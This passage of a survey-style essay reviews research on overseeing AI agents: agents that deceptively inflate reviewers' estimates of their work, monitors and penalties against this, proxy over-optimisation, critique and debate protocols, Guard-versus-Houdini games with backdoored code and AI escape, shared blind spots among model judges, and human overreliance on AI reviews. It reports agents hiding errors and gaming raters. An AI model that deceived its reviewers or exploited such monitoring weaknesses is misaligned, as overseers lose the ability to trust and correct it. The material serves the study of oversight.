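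Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent makes the reviewer overestimate its work more than the best agent would, and gets better ratings as a result. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. In their example, it produces long logs that the user doesn't want, because a silent success could look like a skipped step. They also compare an agent that gets the best possible ratings without doing the best possible work with one that does the best work but doesn't get the best ratings. They prove that if a given run always produces the same visible evidence, the first agent must show at least one of these faults relative to the second.

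The theory is about human reviewers, but the same reasoning applies to a model. In Mohammadi's refund test, the reviewer that saw only the agent's reply couldn't tell when the agent had skipped the eligibility check, so training on its verdicts would give the agent no reason to check eligibility. A reviewer that reads every step has to guess less, though it may still misjudge what it reads. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem arises whenever the evaluator is very uncertain, including about what will happen later.

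One possible remedy is to interpret the ratings in light of what the reviewer believed. In three of four small simulations by Lang and colleagues, this produced the best behaviour where ordinary training didn't. In the fourth, the ratings were compatible with several sets of values, and no amount of feedback could have settled which was right. The method also requires knowing what the reviewer would believe after seeing any given evidence. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler precaution for some cases, which is to give a model that learns to predict people's ratings only what those people saw.

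Another remedy is to look for deception that the ratings miss. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor that reads the whole run and writes a critique of any deception it finds. A separate verifier checks the critique against the record. If the critique is correct, the monitor receives a reward and the agent receives a penalty, and both keep training. In the installation example, hiding an error gains the agent 3.6 in the ratings, so a penalty above 3.6 would remove the incentive if the monitor caught every case. If the monitor caught half, the penalty would have to exceed 7.2.

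With agents of 4 to 8 billion parameters, this method raised success without deception by 15.3% on search questions and 39.8% on WebShop, compared with the strongest alternatives. Li, Liu and colleagues also prove that honest behaviour is the only stable outcome if the penalties are large enough and the verifier's errors are small enough. The method therefore depends on the verifier, which can't recognise a true accusation if the evidence was never recorded.

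### When expert judgement is scarce

Even a reviewer who sees everything may not have time to judge the enormous number of attempts that training requires. The usual solution is a proxy, a cheaper model that learns to imitate the reviewer's judgements and scores most of the attempts. Training for too long leads to over-optimisation, in which the agent learns to get higher scores from the proxy while the reviewer's opinion of its work falls.

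In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether written feedback makes better proxies. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, and the proxy started as a copy of the model in training. Training paused at intervals so that the expert could comment on some of the latest work and the proxy could learn from those comments.

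The percentages here are the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved, where 100% is the result of having the expert score every attempt. An untrained proxy achieved 8% on stories and 39% on research plans. Putting the expert's guidance in the proxy's prompt achieved up to about 35% on both, which for research plans was no better than omitting the guidance. Training the proxy on the expert's written reviews worked much better.

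| Task | Improvement achieved | Expert reviews needed, compared with scoring every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Research plans | 100% | 10 times fewer |

For stories, Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, using as many reviews as the version that achieved 100%. After each update to this proxy, the agent over-optimised against it within 200 training steps. A proxy that learned from the comments alone did as well as one that learned from both comments and scores, given the same amount of data.

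The scores-only proxy also gave its score directly, while the other proxies wrote out their reasoning first. Some of the other proxies' robustness may come from that reasoning rather than from the richer feedback. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

The study partly answers the worry about agents that learn to satisfy a reviewer, because it shows that regular written feedback can keep a proxy close to the expert it imitates for much longer than scores can. But the expert's opinion was also the measure of success, so the experiment couldn't detect work that fooled the expert. The expert also didn't have to guess at hidden actions, because the work being judged was a story or a plan that could be read in full. An expert who read only the flight agent's messages might write thoughtful comments about their clarity and courtesy. Even if a proxy learned those comments perfectly,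 the agent would still learn to announce a forbidden change more clearly and politely.

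## Can a weaker reviewer supervise a stronger agent, and how does reviewing compare with debate?

In Ye and Benton's experiments, the simulated expert was a stronger model than the ones it supervised. Overseeing systems more capable than the reviewer depends instead on the hope that a flaw is easier to check once someone has pointed it out. For example, a supervisor who couldn't have handled the flight change can still confirm from the record that the agent never opened the fare rules before making its offer.

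*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) states this premise explicitly: verifying a bug is easier than finding it, and finding it is easier than never making it. A confirmed flaw shows that a run is faulty, but when the critic finds nothing, the premise doesn't help because the supervisor has no claim to check.

Most experiments on this question use exam questions, short texts or single programs. Only one of the experiments described below tests judges on the records of tool-using agents.

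### What a model can recognise but not explain

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained models to summarise some aspect of a short passage, to say whether a summary had a flaw, and to write critiques. Each model learned all three tasks together, so the critic should know whatever the writer knows. To put the skills on one scale, the researchers measured how good an answer each skill can deliver:

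- $G$ (generator) is the average quality of a single answer.
- $D$ (discriminator) is the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- $C$ (critique) is the quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and the answer with the less severe valid critique wins. People decide which critiques are valid and how severe they are.

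The gaps are then

$$\text{GD} = D - G, \qquad \text{GC} = C - G, \qquad \text{CD} = D - C.$$

As an invented example, suppose the ratings out of seven are $G = 4.0$, $D = 4.6$ and $C = 4.4$. The model's ability to tell some of its poor answers from its good ones adds 0.6 points, and its critiques recover 0.4 of that. The remaining 0.2 is the CD gap, which matters most for oversight because a supervisor can't check a possible flaw that the model detects but doesn't describe.

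On summaries, the CD gap was positive and didn't shrink as models grew. It was also positive on a logic puzzle, but negative on addition and a reading test. The gap can be negative because people, or a program on the synthetic tasks, discard invalid critiques, while the discriminator gets no such help. A positive gap doesn't prove that the model detected a flaw and left it out of its critique. The discriminator might be responding to a careless writing style without detecting any flaw.

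Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their summaries were also harder to criticise. Both trends put a small reviewer at a disadvantage when it reviews a large agent.

Newer models are still better at detecting that a solution is flawed than at identifying the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collected long solutions in which experts had marked the errors, and tested models from 2024 and 2025 such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o distinguished sound solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 did, but identified the error less often. The best model identified the error in 69% of flawed science solutions, 80% of medical ones and 87% of mathematical ones. Another model judged whether each description matched the expert's, so some of the misses may be differences in wording.

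### Review, review of the review, and debate

If critics can be wrong, the supervisor needs a way to test their claims. Three protocols (rules for who speaks and who decides) do this with increasing opposition.

| Protocol | Who speaks | What the judge decides | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single review | One reviewer criticises the run | Whether the critique is right | A critique that the judge accepts |
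| Review of the review | A second reviewer criticises the critique | Whether the critique survives | For the second reviewer, a valid objection |
| Debate | Two opponents argue, often over several rounds | Which side is right | Convincing the judge |

Suppose the flight change sits in the middle of a run of several hundred steps. The judge is a weak model that can reliably check a few steps but can't follow the whole run. The reviewer wrongly blames the missing confirmation at step 5, as the bad flight review did.

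With a single review, the judge looks up step 5, sees that the agent confirmed nothing, and accepts the critique. The critique's facts are all true, but its diagnosis is wrong. A second reviewer could object that confirming the change would only have shown the Thursday flight, so the missing check can't explain the failure. The judge can verify this objection from the message "Reservation updated".

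In a debate, the opponent also has a reason to offer a better explanation, because that helps it win. It says that the fare rules forbid the change and that the agent went wrong at step 3. If the other side replies that the rule doesn't apply to this ticket, the judge has to read only one line of a run of several hundred steps, the lookup at step 1, which shows a basic economy fare.

But an opponent can also mislead the judge. It might attack a correct critique of step 3 by arguing that the airline's tool accepted the change, so the airline must allow it. A judge who doesn't know that the tool relies on the agent to apply the fare rules may find this convincing. Debate therefore works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

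One part of *FindTheFlaws* gives some evidence on how well models review a review. A model reads a program and an argument about whether the program is correct, then has to find what is wrong with the argument. The best model found the problem in 77% of faulty arguments. When the argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, as the bad flight review does, the best model found the problem only 40% of the time. Single human experts matched the reference explanation only 26% of the time on these cases, so the labels themselves may be ambiguous.

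### Most of the benefit comes from one critique

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A critic, played by the same model, decides whether it agrees and argues its own view. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. In the baseline, called consultancy, only the proposer argues.

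According to Elasky and colleagues, debate often helped in earlier experiments when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see, but helped less when nothing was hidden. In their own test, the judge saw the full problem and solution.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

| Task | Strong model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate over consultancy |
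|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (not significant) |

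Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Hearing from two independent consultants didn't have the same effect on the programming tasks, so the gain doesn't come only from more computation.

The size of the gap in solving ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, yet it gained as much as a judge that was almost a match for its debater. According to Elasky and colleagues, a pair benefits only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, and the judges did less of their own checking once a critic had spoken. In the reviewed cases where gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict,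 it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and 16% to 31% of the time with one. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

The benefit of debate came from a single independent review, and the back-and-forth that followed made no measurable difference. In the pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement.

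This may depend on the kind of mistakes the critics made. They mostly approved wrong solutions and seldom invented objections, so the proposer had few false accusations to rebut. Other reviewers raise far more false alarms. In *CAST*, an untrained GPT-4.1 rejected about two thirds of an agent's correct actions. With a critic like that, letting the proposer reply could help much more. The critics also had no reason to deceive the judge. In the successful pairs, the judge's accuracy ended up within three points of the critic's. That is good if the critic is honest, but it doesn't show that the judge could resist a dishonest one.

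### A direction instead of a verdict

A weak reviewer may be able to help a stronger model without judging its work. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the reviewer only to suggest a direction for revision, such as a missing condition or a case to check. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments, and the strong model answers again.

The tests were difficult science questions, written instructions whose completion a program can check, and 60 competition maths problems. On the maths problems, the weak model was Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 40% alone, and the strong model was Qwen3-8B. For the other two tests, the weak model was a 3.8-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-4 and the strong model was the 14-billion-parameter version.

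| Test | Strong model alone, one attempt | With a weak critique, one attempt | Strong model alone, any of 16 attempts right | With weak critiques, any of 8 attempts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| Following instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| Competition maths | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 85.0% |

The last two columns make the comparison fairer, because each attempt with a critique requires the strong model to answer twice. On that basis, the critiques clearly helped with instructions, helped a little with science and didn't help with maths. The science figures in those columns are weaker evidence, because on multiple-choice questions a model can get at least one of 16 answers right largely by varying its choice.

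Even the large gain on instructions seems to come mostly from the strong model reconsidering its answer, and may owe little to the critic. Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique, but they did test bad critiques, choosing ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one where they could. The strong model followed the instructions in at least one of 16 attempts 88.0% of the time with bad critiques, 90.8% with ordinary critiques, and 77.8% with neither critique nor revision.

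Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to give, without a critique, the answer it would give with one. Average success at following instructions rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The training kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, and identifying those required an answer key. A supervisor with only a weaker model couldn't filter critiques this way.

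### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They give each model a score for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the scores are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

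A Guard with the same score as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins one time in eleven. The researchers then measured how the score in each game rises with a model's general ability. As the measure of general ability, they used the model's Elo score in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences.

The fitted lines can be used to predict how well a supervisor would oversee a far more capable system. They also cover nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates are as follows.

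| Game | The Guard's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate's 51.7% success rate is almost no oversight, even though it is much higher than the other rates, because a judge who tossed a coin would win half the debates. The way success changed with capability was more encouraging. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning.

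The backdoor game is the closest to reviewing an agent's work. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot. However, the programs were short, and the models were playing roles assigned by a prompt. The percentages also depend on each game's rules, so they are much better evidence that larger capability gaps make oversight harder than of how much harder.

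### Checking claims about long runs

None of these tests has a weak judge check a claim against the record of a tool-using agent. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its judges read an agent's output and one concrete requirement, then decide whether the output meets it. This resembles checking a flaw that someone has pointed out, because the judge is told what to look for. The coding runs average 49,400 tokens, and the research reports used for comparison average 7,100.

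The scores below are averages of accuracy on met and unmet requirements, so guessing gives 50.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding runs | Coding runs, tool use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in each column | 94.7 | 89.4 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 89.3 | 70.8 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 | 74.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 59.2 |

The small models were within ten points of the best on reports but trailed by 17 to 19 points on coding runs, where two of them did little better than guessing on requirements about tools. To check such a requirement, a judge may have to inspect every relevant call in the run. The reports and coding runs differ in more than length, but the result suggests that the premise about checking flaws is weaker when the evidence is scattered through a long record. A critique that cites the exact step should make checking easier, but these requirements didn't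 cite any steps.

A judge can make mistakes even when a requirement is concrete. In one example, an agent had to avoid revealing its hidden instructions. It refused to paste a secret API key from a file, but revealed the hidden rule by giving it as the reason. The judge classified the response as a proper refusal and passed it.

### Shared blind spots

All of these protocols depend on at least one participant being able to see the error. If the reviewer and the agent tend to make the same mistakes, adding a reviewer may help little.

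Measuring this requires a correction for chance, since two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected if their errors were independent. Error consistency is

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91%, then $k = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

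Nine models judged other models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across 130 models, more capable models also made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that models from the same developer share more errors.

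A model is especially lenient with its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own, after allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each author's errors were.

Some evidence supports using a different model as the reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4's skill rather than from its being a different model. Gemini 2.5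 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better as a reviewer than Opus.

Some arithmetic shows why a different but weaker reviewer can disappoint. Suppose two reviewers miss shares $e_1$ and $e_2$ of faults, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. The share that both miss is

$$e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

Reviewers whose errors are less correlated don't necessarily share fewer errors. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of faults. If a second reviewer also misses 10% and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the two miss the same 5.5% of faults. If the second reviewer instead misses half of all faults, the shared misses rise to 6.5%, even with a correlation of only 0.1. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the same general point, and adds that looking for contradictions between models won't reveal an error on which they consistently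 agree.

Using a different type of model doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised judging models from two vendors on grading against set criteria, and found that the two types made correlated errors.

These findings come from exam questions, images and short texts, and may not fully apply to agents' runs. Peng and colleagues' scores on coding runs suggest that models' mistakes vary more there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88 on requirements about planning and 72 on those about tool use, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84 on planning and 90 on tool use, so the two can't be making all the same mistakes.

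When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models gained more on tasks where the two models differed more. This suggests that a weak supervisor can pass on knowledge the stronger model lacks.

### When there is no single flaw to point to

Suppose an agent spends 300 steps estimating whether a company can afford a new factory, and leans slightly towards optimism in dozens of places. Its conclusion is wrong, but each step is defensible. An honest critic may be convinced of the error but have no faulty step to show the judge. Debate theory has a related worry, called the obfuscated-arguments problem, about arguments that are persuasive but hard to evaluate. Elasky and colleagues argue that the formal problem doesn't directly apply to their own protocol, but they cite prover-estimator debate, a 2025 proposal by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras that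 aims to reduce this risk. Errors are also easier to demonstrate in the tasks Elasky and colleagues use, because every wrong program fails on some input and the critic needs to show only one.

Work that is too large to judge whole is usually split into smaller questions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this may fail when AI agents carry out safety research and people combine the results to estimate whether the next model is safe. They give two reasons. Some of the smaller questions, such as how much one experiment reveals about a different model, still require judgements on which experts disagree. The answers also share assumptions, so they can't be combined as if they were independent. The paper contains no experiments.

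Recombining answers is difficult because the checks behind them may not be independent. Suppose each of three checks on an agent's run multiplies the odds that the run is sound by four. Starting from even odds, three independent checks raise the odds to 64 to 1, or 98%. If all three rely on the same reading of the fare rules, they may amount to a single check, and the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. Treating them as independent would then produce far too much confidence, even if each check was done correctly.

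The same uncertainty affects verdicts on parts of a run. The best reviewer in *OSWorld-Pro* judges single subgoals with 94.1% accuracy. It would judge all nine subgoals correctly in only 58% of runs if its errors were independent, but in 94.1% of runs if they all fell in the same few runs.

Bowkis and colleagues say that splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they call the extent to which this holds an open question. To reduce the number of pieces to combine, they suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring those studies by how well another agent can predict the original findings from them. Having the agent pick out the most important existing studies would be simpler, but the supervisor would then have to trust its judgement of what is important.

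## Do people supervise agents better with a model's review in hand?

In most of the debate experiments, the judge was another model. If the judge is a person, a model's review may help them notice faults they would have missed, but it may also lead them into new errors. Whether the review helps more than it harms depends heavily on how much of it they see.

### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

CriticGPT was OpenAI's attempt, in 2024, to help people check a model's work. It was a version of GPT-4 that read a question and ChatGPT's answer, usually a short program, and attached comments to the passages it considered faulty. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it in four steps:

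1. A contractor edited one of ChatGPT's programs to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They were supposed to check that an existing critic missed it at least once in three tries.
2. The same contractor ranked several critiques of the altered program.
3. A second model learned to predict these rankings.
4. Training made CriticGPT more likely to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

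Because contractors had inserted the bug themselves, they knew that every good critique should mention it. They agreed less about critiques of unaltered programs, and critics trained only on those programs did much worse.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They wrote fewer comments than the model and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, the best-known result is a 63% preference for CriticGPT's critiques. That preference was over critiques written by people, according to the abstract of OpenAI's paper, but over critiques written by ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

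McAleese and colleagues also had contractors start from a CriticGPT critique, which they could cut, edit or extend. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added any. The resulting critiques covered the serious bugs about as fully as CriticGPT's own and more fully than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. The model supplied most of the findings, and people mainly removed false ones. Some false findings remained, and OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes mislabelled an answer after reading about a bug that didn't exist.

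A critic that makes more claims will find more bugs and invent more. McAleese and colleagues made this balance adjustable. Their software writes 28 critiques of a program and keeps the critique $c$ with the highest value of

$$S(c) = r(c) + \lambda\, n(c),$$

where $r(c)$ is the score from the model trained on the rankings and $n(c)$ is the number of passages the critique comments on. Suppose one critique makes two comments and scores 1.0, while another makes five and scores 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.05$ the short one wins, 1.10 to 0.95. With $\lambda = 0.15$ the long one wins, 1.45 to 1.30. The researchers didn't know which setting would help people most. A contractor with 50 minutes can afford to throw out a few false claims, but someone who has to clear a hundred runs in a day probably can't.

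In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. People who read its critiques found a serious fault in 24% of the answers it flagged. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates how much critiques help people find faults, because the 24% covers only flagged answers and some readers may have believed false critiques.

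These programs were short, and each bug was in one place. Neither is usually true of an agent's run.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) later varied how much of a model's work people could see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked people to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker made 50 attempts at each sentence, each time searching the web, picking out quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with it.

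On 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right more often (71.3% versus 60.5%). Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of help, each with a separate group of about 70 people. The table shows the main results on the 280 uncertain sentences. Where it gives no figure, it shows whether people did significantly better or worse than those without help.

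| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
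| The same, with confidence | 84% | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the quotations with search results clearly raised average accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Judging by the first row, accuracy may have started nearer 67%, which would make the gain larger. The quotations seem to help because the fact-checker can find the right page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The debate format removed both the harm and the benefit, perhaps because people ignored it.

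The last column shows overreliance, meaning people do worse with help than without it on the items the AI gets wrong. This happened even though the interface repeatedly warned them that the assistant could mislead them.

Average accuracy can hide overreliance because, as with rescued and spoiled runs, the overall effect depends on how many items the AI gets right and how many it gets wrong. People shown quotations, reasoning and a verdict gained about 15 points on the roughly 60% of items the AI got right, so a loss of 22 points on the rest would cancel the gain. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same gain and loss would raise average accuracy by 13 points. The help would look excellent on average, even though it made people much worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is the main reason to have a supervisor.

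In the flight run, the safest help would show the supervisor the line with the basic economy fare and the rule against changing such tickets, without saying where the run failed. Jain and colleagues withheld the verdict altogether, so it's still unknown whether the verdict would do less damage if people saw it after the evidence.

In a later round, people from the same pool had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a clear difference on the uncertain sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

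Practice probably accounts for part of the study's most encouraging result. When the AI handled the sentences it was certain about and people with quotations handled the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when those people had no help. But the unassisted people had worked earlier, with less practice. In the later round, the combination reached 90.3% with unassisted people.

### The same asymmetry on harder tasks

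*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks than fact-checking single sentences. It tested GPT-5-mini and people who were not specialists on 1,886 questions from nine sources, including expert science, long stories and the detection of deception. Excluding one source that was too easy for the AI, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time.

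Choosing between the human and AI answers according to their confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 points. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect choices could have added at most 8.9 points to the AI's accuracy. The AI's confidence also did little to identify those questions. On the deception questions, it did not indicate at all whether the AI was right.

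On questions where the AI was least confident, people could see its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance.

Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but it doesn't meet Jain and colleagues' definition, because people did no worse on the AI's mistakes than they had alone. Still, the help did little for them on those mistakes, where a supervisor is most useful. People also tended to stick with the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

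Another method split each question into about nine parts. The AI answered the parts it was sure of, people answered the rest, and the AI combined the answers. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories, did not improve deception detection, and lowered accuracy by 42 points on expert science questions. The groups were small, so these figures are rough. The reason it failed on deception is clear, though. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI split the task into questions about the gardening advice and included none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving deceptively.

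### Research that confirms the wrong answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers time to check GPT-4's answers, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The 48 questions covered law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each person first estimated the probability of each possible answer, then saw GPT-4's answer with a warning that it was usually but not always right. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written for each question.

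People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers and skipping the research. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

After doing their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. When they found no evidence against the answer, many took that as support for it. One participant wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". The research helped somewhat, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but it seldom exposed a mistake.

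These participants committed to a judgement before they saw the AI's, as psychologists often suggest, but that wasn't enough to protect them. The study had no group that skipped this step, so the step may still have helped a little.

Recchia and colleagues also offer a less encouraging explanation for an early success in scalable oversight. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On factual exam questions, the chats that led to right answers were shorter, and people did best when they didn't chat at all. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Harder questions would also produce longer chats, so the pattern doesn't prove they did this. But that strategy would produce the same success even if nobody caught any of the model's errors,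 and it would stop working as oversight once the model knew more than the person about everything.

### Reading one agent's run

Questions with short answers don't test the main difficulty of supervising agents, which is that their records are long. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an interface for watching and steering an agent that uses a web browser. The interface shows the agent's plan, each action with an explanation, summaries and screenshots.

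In the first study, people worked with the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong figure. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the people affected noticed. The estimate was in the record, but participants found the record long and repetitive, and several looked closely only if the final answer seemed odd.

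The second study tested three shorter ways to present a finished run. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions, and another was a written answer with links to screenshots. The third, a specification, listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wouldn't bring guests. People judged 39% of wrong results correctly with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the specification. The specification also took the longest. Each design had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

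People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that the agent visited the right website and searched for the right thing, but not that it misread the page. In the flight run, every action in the left-hand column looks sensible in a summary, but the agent failed to open the fare rules at step 3. A list of requirements could include that step, which a flowchart of the agent's actions would leave out.

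The final interface therefore showed the requirements and assumptions beside the full record and linked each one to the step and screenshot that supported it. Twelve new participants judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the results were wrong. The counts in the first two rows follow from the published averages.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
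| Wrong results that people caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two answers. Both were correct results that people had wrongly rejected when using the ordinary record. The new interface didn't help people catch more errors, but they caught errors faster, and they were more confident when they missed one.

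The design of the test may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared the notes by hand from the agent's own account, so the interface showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. A reviewer that checked the requirements independently might have given people better information. But reviewer models also tend to accept the agent's account, as the tests on customer-service runs showed, and a false tick from a reviewer would look just as convincing.

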